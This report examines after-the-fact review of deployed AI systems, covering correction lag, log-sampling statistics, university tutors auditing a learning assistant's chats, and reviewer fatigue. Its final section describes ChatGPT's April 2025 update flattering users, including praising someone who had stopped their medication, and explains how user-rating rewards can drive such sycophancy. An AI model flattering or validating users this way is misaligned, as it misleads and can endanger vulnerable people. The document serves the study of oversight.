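# Reviewing deployed AI systems after the fact: logs, audits and the delay before retraining

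## What after-the-fact review is and where the delay comes from

People check many of the AI systems now in use only after they have acted. When reviewers find a problem in the logs or through an audit, they change a setting, go back to an older version or retrain the model to improve later outputs. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a small case at a German university, where 159 students in a statistics lecture chatted with an AI learning assistant about their exercises. Eight tutors each had to read at least five anonymised chat logs a week and note where the assistant had behaved badly. The student already had the answer by the time a tutor opened the log. The tutors' feedback led to one model update over three months.

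Faas and colleagues class after-the-fact review as asynchronous oversight, a term from Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which distinguishes the ways a person can take part in running an AI system. (Kevin Baum is an author of both papers.) In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews the system's operation periodically, for instance through daily logs or weekly audits, and can intervene only after some delay. The intervention, such as setting new parameters or retraining, changes what the system does in future but not the decision under review, which has already taken effect.

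### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI have used "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux mention an annotator who labels training examples whenever a learning system prompts them to, and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They propose a causal distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override an output, or alter the process itself.

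An influential scale of automation levels puts a computer that acts once a human approves right next to one that acts unless a human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role is different in kind at these two levels, because if the person doesn't respond, only the second computer acts.

Neither position guarantees good supervision. Someone who must click "approve" on every case can do so without looking at it, and Baum and Laux call someone a human overseer only if they are prepared and actually able to monitor a system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. "Asynchronous" describes only the reviewer's position in the process, and whether the review achieves anything is mostly an empirical question.

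People on the loop can correct a system in three modes. In synchronous oversight, someone watches the system at work and can step in before an output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, someone reviews the system's work afterwards. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits on what the system may do before it acts, and revise those limits between runs. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show how one system can mix these roles. If the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route but the driver can overrule it, the driver is on the loop, synchronously, for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone can set its sensitivity in advance, which is anticipatory oversight. An engineer who studied last month's braking records and ordered a software change would be overseeing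 the same function asynchronously.

The asynchronous and anticipatory modes are less distinct in practice than in theory, since a reviewer who finds a bad answer on Monday may write a new rule for the system on Tuesday. Baum and Laux separate the two by the question the person asks. A reviewer of past outputs asks whether a decision was acceptable, while a person setting limits asks whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Baum and Laux also require that people can revisit the limits after seeing how the system behaves, because otherwise every design choice would count as oversight. They suspect that the anticipatory mode may stay workable where AI agents act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to react.

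Review is synchronous if the reviewer can still stop an output before it takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. Suppose a lender's system scores loan applications overnight and sends its letters at noon, unless a clerk who reviews the batch in the morning pulls one out. The clerk reads each decision hours after the system made it but can still stop it, which Baum and Laux call "synchronous with latency". A reviewer who reads a chat ten seconds after the user has read it is asynchronous. Baum and Laux's example of the boundary case, decisions that go out only after batch review, seems to fit poorly with the rest of their scheme. If nothing can go out without the reviewer's sign-off, then by their definition the reviewer is a gate, and so in the loop.

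Terminology varies. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for anything people do before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" mainly for governance and work after the fact. By these definitions, an operator who can stop an output in real time is exercising control, while someone reading last week's logs is doing oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish three layers: a real-time layer that corrects single outputs, a systemic layer that recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system, and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. Most asynchronous review belongs to the systemic layer.

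### Provider runtime and deployer runtime

The organisation that reads the logs often can't change the model. Baum and Laux take two roles from the EU's AI Act, which gives each role its own duties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Provider runtime lasts from the system's first deployment to its withdrawal. Deployer runtime covers only the periods when the system is processing inputs and producing outputs for that deployer.

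The deployer's cycle of design, use and inspection takes place within the provider's runtime. Suppose a firm builds a customer-service assistant on another company's language model. In the design phase, the firm writes the assistant's instructions and decides which questions go to a human. The assistant then answers customers, which is the use phase. On Friday a member of staff inspects a sample of the week's chats, and the firm uses her findings to revise the next week's instructions, which starts the cycle again. The firm may repeat this cycle fifty times during one unbroken provider runtime. The Friday inspection therefore falls outside deployer runtime but within provider runtime, which is where Baum and Laux place asynchronous oversight.

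The assistant goes on answering customers while she reads, so "outside runtime" refers to the function of her work, not its timing. In its design phase, her firm can change its own instructions, thresholds and routing, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If the fault lies in the weights, all she can do on her own is work around it or stop using the system. Similarly, in a radiology example in Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

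A provider's correction may also fail to reach her. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives Claude a system prompt in its own apps, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic updates this prompt from time to time, but according to its *System prompts*, the updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other firms build on the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers developers a model called "chat-latest" that follows the one in ChatGPT and changes regularly, but OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends other models for production use. A deployer who takes that advice avoids some of ChatGPT's new faults, but for the same reason may have to wait for its corrections or do without them.

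### Five stages of delay

The time from a failure's first appearance in use to a working correction in use is the correction lag. It breaks down into five stages:

- detection, until someone with a duty to act notices that something is wrong;
- diagnosis, until someone knows the cause;
- decision, until someone with the authority chooses what to do;
- making the fix;
- rollout, until the fix is running wherever the fault was.

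This division into stages is this report's own, but it resembles the loop in Gaube and colleagues, in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. It splits "intervene" into making a fix and getting it into use, because the two can take very different lengths of time and fall to different organisations. The stages can overlap. A team may release a stopgap, a quick measure that leaves the weights unchanged, long before it understands the cause.

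Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates for most of the stages. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. Users complained early in the month, but the company could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. On 29 August a routine change in how it spread traffic across servers made the bug much worse, and staff did not immediately connect the new complaints with that change. Anthropic began rolling out the fix on 4 September. It finished on its own platform and Google Cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's cloud service by 18 September. The whole process took six weeks. Detection took about three of them, rollout took nearly two, and diagnosing the bug, deciding what to do and making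 the fix took the rest.

Detection was slow here partly because Anthropic's privacy controls, which exist for good reason, limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The people who could have recognised the fault therefore often could not see it. Anthropic's standard tests also missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Manheim and Homewood note more generally that auditing logs for past errors helps only if the audit can identify what happened.

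Periodic review adds its own delay. With weekly reviews, a fault that starts at a random time waits three and a half days on average for the next one, and reviewers will usually miss a rare fault the first time. If they read 40 randomly chosen logs a week and one log in a thousand contains the fault, their chance of seeing it in a given week is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. On average, they would take about 25 weeks to find the first example. User complaints can reveal a fault much sooner, if users can tell something is wrong.

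The later stages can also account for most of the delay. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in its coding tool in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default "reasoning effort", the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company had made the change on purpose and told users about it, so there was no bug to find. It first made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on the default, and on 7 April it restored the old one. Much of that 34-day lag seems to have been spent deciding what to do. The second fault was a bug, shipped on 26 March, that made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. The company took over a week to discover and confirm the cause, because two unrelated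 internal experiments hid the symptom from its own engineers. It fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

Organisations can do some of this work before anything fails. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a four-part process borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Preparation includes agreeing on what will trigger a correction, who may order it, and what customers will fall back on if the service stops. This shortens the decision stage but does little to speed up diagnosis.

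### The levers, from fastest to slowest

Suspension is usually the quickest response. O'Brien and colleagues list several forms, including blocks on particular users, limits on how many outputs a model may produce per hour, restrictions on features, bans on certain uses and full shutdown. Suspension doesn't change the model or fix the cause of the failure, and it removes good outputs along with bad ones. Customers who depend on the service may suffer more from the suspension than from the fault, so O'Brien and colleagues exempt safety-critical customers from a new hourly limit in their worked scenario. A provider that has openly released a model's weights has largely lost the ability to suspend it, because the provider no longer controls who runs the model.

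The next option is to change the system prompt or add a filter, which can take effect within hours. A prompt changes what goes into the model and an output filter changes what comes out, but the weights stay the same. Any tendency in them can therefore show up again if someone deletes the instruction or reaches the model by a route where it doesn't apply. These changes can also cause new problems. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding tool's system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but after release a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in one test. The company removed the line four days after shipping it.

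Quick fixes can also hide the real fault. In December 2024 Anthropic found that some of its chips occasionally dropped the most probable next word from consideration, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been masking a deeper bug, which then began to corrupt answers.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose a fix that falls between instructing a model and retraining it. Major model updates are costly and infrequent, they argue, so deployed models carry known safety gaps in the meantime. Their patch is a short string of trained values placed in front of the model's input, and it adds 0.003% to LLaMA-2's parameter count. They report safety gains on toxicity, bias and harmful requests comparable to those of a better-aligned model. But the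 patch steers the model toward a safer reference model, which must already exist, and it leaves the original weights unchanged.

A rollback removes a faulty version from use by returning to an earlier one. When OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday started a rollback that took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rollback also removes the improvements that came with the bad update and brings back the older version's weaknesses. It doesn't fix faults that both versions share. Nor does it change the training process, so the next model may have the same problem unless someone finds the cause.

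Retraining changes the weights and is usually the slowest way to change a model's behavior. OpenAI says it trains the models in ChatGPT by starting with a base model that has already learned from a large body of data. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches this model to produce responses like a set of ideal examples, written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, the training process scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may combine several reward signals, for correctness, safety or whether users liked the answer, and how much each one counts affects the resulting model.

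Developers can use reviewers' findings at either training step, as new examples of good answers or as a change to the reward signals. A new reward signal shifts behaviour across many prompts, including ones that no reviewer looked at. The new model then has to be evaluated again before release. In 2025, OpenAI's evaluation consisted of automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. If the developers have misjudged the cause of a fault, it remains after retraining and evaluation.

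### Counting what gets through

While the lag runs, the system goes on making decisions. A simple formula gives the scale of the exposure:

expected failures = decisions per day × failure rate × days of lag

A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong produces 100 failures a day, or 1,400 if the correction takes 14 days. If a stopgap goes in after day 3 and prevents 80% of the failures, the total falls to 520. There are 300 failures in the first three days and 20 a day, or 220, in the remaining eleven.

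Without a stopgap, the full correction would have to arrive in 5.2 days to keep failures to 520. Halving the lag from 14 days to 7 would still leave 700. On these numbers, a crude stopgap prevents more failures than retraining twice as fast, but only if it comes early, since the same stopgap after day 10 leaves 1,080. Nobody can apply a stopgap to a fault that nobody has noticed, so each day before detection adds the full 100 failures.

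The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but real rates change. Anthropic's routing bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A damage estimate based on the initial rate would have been too low by a factor of twenty for that hour. Where the rate or the traffic changes, theயdamage has to be calculated day by day. It also has to be calculated separately for each platform where the model is used, because exposure can differ greatly between them. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

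A total also doesn't show which users the failures affect or how severe each failure is. About 30% of the users of Anthropic's coding tool who were active during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go to the same one.

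## University tutors reviewing an AI assistant's chat logs

In the German statistics course, eight tutors were responsible for noticing failures in the learning assistant's chats, in addition to holding weekly tutorials and grading exercises. A review interface showed them each conversation with instructions for writing feedback on it. Faas and colleagues call this feedback "normative" because the tutor writes how the assistant ought to have behaved. For example, a tutor can object to a hint that is factually correct but gives away too much of the solution.

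Students learned at the start of the semester that tutors would read their conversations, and they could opt out. The tutors were advanced students in computing subjects, and half of them were new to tutoring. On average, they rated their understanding of language models at 3.25 out of 5.

The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the semester. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week, which came to 40 a week for all the tutors together, or 480 over twelve weeks. If each interaction was one conversation and no two tutors read the same one, this minimum covered about a fifth of the total.

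Faas and colleagues studied what this work is like over several months. One of them sat in on twelve weekly meetings between the tutors and the teaching assistants and took notes without joining in. After six weeks and again after twelve, the researchers held a one-hour workshop in which the tutors wrote down their experiences and then worked in groups of four to sort them. The researchers also used four questionnaires about the work over the semester. None of them belonged to the team that ran the course, which made it easier for the tutors to complain.

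The researchers sorted the answers under five qualities of good oversight work: it should be stimulating, give a sense of mastery, leave the overseer some autonomy, connect them with other people and be tolerable. The list comes from research on job design. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) applied it to oversight in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They also held workshops where computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers each, and then sketched the interface they would have liked.

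### What the tutors said

The tutors had enough freedom in how they reviewed the logs and found the workload manageable, but they disliked the repetition. Six of the eight brought it up in the first workshop and all eight did in the second, using words like "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They talked about the task less and less in the weekly meetings as the semester went on.

Some tutors found the reviewing rewarding. One described reporting a fault as "a dopamine hit", and others liked learning from the students' prompts or used the chats to reflect on their own teaching. But Faas and colleagues are wary of making the task more instructive, because a tutor who learns from the assistant's answers may become less able to judge them independently.

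Seven tutors said in the first workshop that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. It had no effect on the assistant for the first eight weeks, because the lecturer wanted to find out how good the feedback was and how it might change the assistant's behaviour before exposing students to the changes. This was sensible, since the tutors' comments conflicted. One tutor noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one chat and its opposite in another.

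The drawback of the precaution was that if a tutor reported an over-generous hint in the first week, students went on getting such hints for about two months. Detection was quick here, and nearly all of the correction lag came from the decision to wait. Feedback from the last few weeks could only help students in later years.

Most of the tutors did not feel more competent with practice. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor reported a growing sense of mastery on the questionnaire, and some tutors' scores fell.

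The tutors also missed working with students. Several had taken the job to help people, but reading anonymous logs gave them no contact with anyone. On the questionnaires, reviewing fell furthest below the rest of the tutoring job on the measure of connection with other people. One tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

### Six changes, one of them to the assistant

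In week 9 the researchers added five interface features and changed the assistant itself, which they count as a sixth interface change.

| Change | What it did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by criteria such as length | Seven of eight valued the control, and the work became more varied |
| Peer sharing | Let a tutor post a chat with a comment for the other tutors | Created a sense of community |
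| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on the feedback they had written | Helped, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Let a tutor set a chat aside | Little needed for that, but one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let a tutor write to the anonymous student | Useful for correcting specific mistakes, but students couldn't reply |
| Changed assistant | Put the tutors' feedback into effect | Helped, but happened only once |

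The researchers revised the assistant's system prompt to reflect recurring themes in the tutors' feedback, without retraining the model. The new instructions were mainly to keep explanations of context short and make hints less revealing. At least one tutor noticed the difference, and seven of the eight reported more mastery afterwards. Yet in the second workshop, all eight still asked whether their feedback mattered.

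The tutors praised peer sharing, but all except one then gave the task the same or a lower rating for connection with other people. Faas and colleagues suspect that some contact made the tutors more aware of how little they had.

Faas and colleagues call the missing sense of impact "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". A screen can show a tutor what her comment changed only if somebody has used the comment to change something. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make the same point more generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arguing that an overseer is effective only with enough causal power, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. They describe an overseer whose actions have no effect by default as having only "pseudo-options". The tutors were close to that position before week 9, although the lecturer did intend to learn from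 their comments.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for how much a hint should reveal or how long an explanation should be. Better software could show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone on the teaching team or at the provider has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision.

The argument is convincing, but the study can't show how much of the frustration came from reviewing after the fact and how much came from the course acting on the reviews only once. The tutors expected that more frequent changes would make the repetition easier to bear. They might have been much happier in a course that revised its prompt every two weeks and told them which comments had led to which line.

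The study had eight participants, all in one course, so the researchers ran no statistical tests and treated the questionnaires as supporting evidence. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. All six changes arrived together near the end of the semester, when the tutors' other work was probably getting heavier. The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, so it does not show how many faults they missed.

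### What 40 conversations can reveal

The tutors' weekly quota is enough to work out what they could have missed by chance alone. Suppose a share *p* of all conversations contains a particular fault, and reviewers draw *n* conversations at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one example is therefore:

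1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the tutors read 40 distinct conversations a week and a fault appears in 1% of them, they have a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of seeing it in any given week. The first sighting takes about three weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.33), but there is a 30% chance that they will still have seen nothing by then. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, they need to read 299 conversations, which takes about seven and a half weeks.

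The formula slightly understates the chance of catching a faulty conversation in a course this small. If two of about 208 weekly conversations are faulty, drawing 40 without repeats gives a 35% chance of including at least one of them. Overlap between tutors lowers that chance, because eight tutors who each draw five conversations without consulting one another will cover only about 37 different ones on average.

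If the tutors read 40 conversations in a week and find nothing wrong, the assistant might still be failing in about one conversation in fourteen. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which 40 conversations would still all be clean 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 7.2%.

A shortcut for this bound is 3 ÷ *n*, here 7.5%. Medical researchers use it when they find no side effects in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying harms from treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the same shortcut to recommend roughly 3 ÷ *q* clean audits of a kind of task before anyone stops reviewing it, where *q* is the error rate at which skipping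 review becomes acceptable. For an acceptable rate of 1%, that means about 300 clean conversations, which the eight tutors would need until the eighth week to read.

These numbers are valid only if the assistant stays the same while the sample builds up. After the prompt revision in week 9, the earlier conversations were evidence about a different system. To learn how often the revised assistant failed, the tutors had to start counting again, with only a few weeks left.

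The numbers are also right only if a tutor who opens a faulty conversation recognises the fault. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates audits of listed companies in the United States, has a standard on sampling called *AS 2315*. *AS 2315* defines sampling risk as the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one a full check would give. Reading more documents reduces that risk, but it doesn't reduce nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that an auditor examines a document containing a misstatement and doesn't notice it.

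Reviewers can miss many of an AI system's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. They had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

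Multiplying *p* by *d*, the chance that a reviewer recognises a fault when reading it, accounts for such misses in the formula. If *d* is 40%, the chance of catching a 1% fault in a given week drops from 33% to 15%, and the average wait rises from three weeks to almost seven. A clean week is then consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%. The tutors' actual *d* could be higher or lower, because checking code during a live task differs from reading a finished chat.

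When the standard is unclear, even *p* has no definite value. If one tutor thinks a hint reveals too much and another thinks it reveals too little, they will count different failures in the same chats. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommends several human raters for subjective judgements. On a fixed budget, this means a smaller sample. If two tutors read each conversation, the course covers 20 a week instead of 40, and its weekly chance of drawing an example of a fault that affects 1% of conversations falls to 18%.

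### When a filter picks the conversations

The sampling formula applies to random draws, but the tutors probably weren't choosing logs at random even before they got the filter. According to Faas and colleagues, one advantage of after-the-fact review is that tutors could skip most interactions and select those they could meaningfully review. The filter made this selection more deliberate.

Filtering for long conversations can help tutors find more failures for the same effort. A larger course might have 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are long. If ten of the long ones and nine of the 900 short ones contain a fault, the overall failure rate is 1.9%. Tutors who read 40 conversations at random should expect to find 0.76 faulty ones, while those who read 40 long ones should expect to find four. If each long conversation takes twice as long to read, tutors can read only 20 in the same time,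 but they should still expect to find two faulty ones, well over twice as many as by reading at random.

Tutors who read only long chats cannot tell how often the assistant fails across the whole course. If they applied the 10% failure rate among long chats to the whole course, they would overstate the rate about fivefold. They would also never see a fault that occurs only in short chats. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, financial auditors may select items that look suspicious or have a history of error, but they may not project the results to the items they didn't examine. A sample can be representative only if every item has a chance of being selected.

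Reviewers can get some of both benefits by dividing the conversations into groups and drawing at random within each. In the imaginary course, the tutors might read 20 long chats and 20 short ones. They would then weight each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations:

estimated failure rate = 0.1 × rate in long chats + 0.9 × rate in short chats

If they find two faults among the long chats and none among the short ones, the estimate is 1%. This estimate is rough, because 20 clean short chats are compatible with a 14% failure rate among short chats. But the method doesn't bias the estimate towards either group, and it samples more of the rare, important conversations than a plain random draw would. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but should make up a much larger share of the sample. They also advise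 anyone who flags bad conversations with an automatic scanner to read some unflagged ones, to find out what the scanner misses.

A simpler compromise is to let the tutors pick most of their reading and assign the rest at random. Ten random conversations a week are nearly useless on their own, since even if all ten are clean, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Over twelve weeks the sample grows to 120, and if all are clean and the assistant hasn't changed, that upper bound falls to 2.5%.

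The tutors liked using the filter to focus on the most stimulating chats, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to contain faults. Some had complained that the chats were too long, and because the quota counted conversations rather than hours, a tired tutor could meet it with five short ones. The filter may have made the job more bearable and the review worse, but the study has no data to settle this.

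### Reviewing for months

Bored reviewers may also start to miss more faults. There is little direct evidence on how well people spot faults in chat logs after months of reading, and Dubois and colleagues note that much of what is known about log analysis is in blog posts and internal reports. The closest long-run evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. Unlike log reviewers, they can reject the code before it enters a project, but their work is similarly repetitive.

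In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 such reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between reviewers' first and last tenths of experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues think the code spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

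One explanation is that the agents got better. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But good code needs fewer comments, so better agents could produce the same pattern. Approval also tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. This is some evidence against the idea that everyone's agents were simply improving, though experience and date rise together for any one reviewer and are hard to separate. In the same projects, approval of human-written code was flat or falling while approval of the agents' code rose, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

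Trust can reduce checking even without fatigue. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which the reviewer was an AI model. When the prompt gave the drafts' error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the prompt gave the true rate, it looked something up in all 40. A human reviewer who has read a hundred clean chats may come to expect a low error rate without being told one.

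Feedback on the reviewers' own work might help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results on the first three tasks before they began the next three. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain part of the gain. The effect of seeing one obvious failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only one of eleven when a faultless task came in between. Those groups are tiny, but a tutor reading chat logs may go through dozens of faultless conversations between two bad ones.

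Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend rotation, and shifts that let overseers rest. For agents whose logs are too long to read in full, they suggest comparing the summary of what the agent did with the raw record. The tutors wanted to review similar chats in groups. Faas and colleagues point out that reading summaries instead of chats would make the work more varied, but the tutors would then have to rely on the summaries.

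A course could also measure its reviewers directly by slipping a few conversations with known faults into each tutor's weekly reading and counting how many the tutor reports. This would give an estimate of *d*. If the estimate fell over the semester, the teaching team would know that a run of clean reviews had become weaker evidence that the assistant was working well.

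## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and its rollback

OpenAI both develops ChatGPT's models and runs the service, so in April 2025 it did not have to wait for someone else to make changes, as the tutors did after reporting a bad hint. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, the company withdrew it within five days. Training a less flattering model took until August, and related work on conversations with people in distress continued after that.

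The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the changes to its responses as subtle, but users soon complained that it praised almost anything. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying reports. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI calls all of this "sycophancy", including replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions.

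| Date in 2025 | What happened | Stage of the correction lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolled out the update | The fault appeared in use |
| 25–27 April | Staff monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback | Detection |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff concluded that the model was misbehaving and chose to act | End of detection; decision |
| Late that night | OpenAI changed the system prompt | Making and rolling out a stopgap |
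| 28–29 April | OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours | Rollout of the rollback |
| 29 April–2 May | OpenAI published two accounts of the likely cause | Diagnosis |

OpenAI diagnosed the problem last because it could roll back the update without knowing the cause. It only had to know that the previous version was better, and it had nothing new to build. The rollback still took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

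The first public explanation, from OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, was wrong or at least incomplete. He wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator then published what he claimed were the prompts before and after the fix. Fortune (2025) quotes a line from the older one that told the model to match the user's "vibe". According to the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI later said that this line hadn't caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Changing only the prompt would have left the faulty weights in use.

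The end of the detection period is also debatable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted around the time of the launch that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. Someone with the authority to act therefore knew of a problem almost immediately, though OpenAI probably didn't know how bad it was until Sunday.

Firms that built on the model may have had a harder time. The Decoder notes that a version for developers, "chatgpt-4o-latest", followed the model in ChatGPT. These firms therefore probably received the update too, but presumably not the new system prompt.

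### How user ratings can reward flattery

The April update added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × user score

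where *w* is the weight on users' ratings. Someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when *w* passes one third, although neither signal has changed and nobody has asked for flattery.

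With the same numbers, testing each change separately might not reveal the problem. If two teams each add a signal that favours agreeable replies, with a weight of 0.2, either addition is harmless alone, but together they make up 0.4 of the total and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI similarly reported that several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial individually. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

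How much the ratings contributed to the problem is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the rollback, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May attributes it to several changes and calls this an "early assessment". OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the ratings, which would be the natural way to settle the question.

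Either way, a form of after-the-fact correction helped to produce the failure. A user who gives a reply a thumbs up or down is judging an output that has already taken effect, and training uses that judgement to change later outputs. Asynchronous oversight is supposed to work this way, but the user isn't acting as an overseer. The tutors were asked how the assistant ought to have behaved, while ChatGPT users say whether they liked a reply, often without knowing if its praise was deserved. More ratings would have reduced random error without removing this bias.

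Negative ratings may still be a good way to find conversations worth reading, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The risk comes from training directly on ratings without checking what they reward. This matters more for a company such as Cursor, which has retrained a coding model on user behaviour in cycles of about five hours.

### Why the launch tests missed it

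Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing one. But some expert testers who tried the new model by hand said it "felt" slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated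 language.

Accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the launch process had no way to take the team's warning into account.

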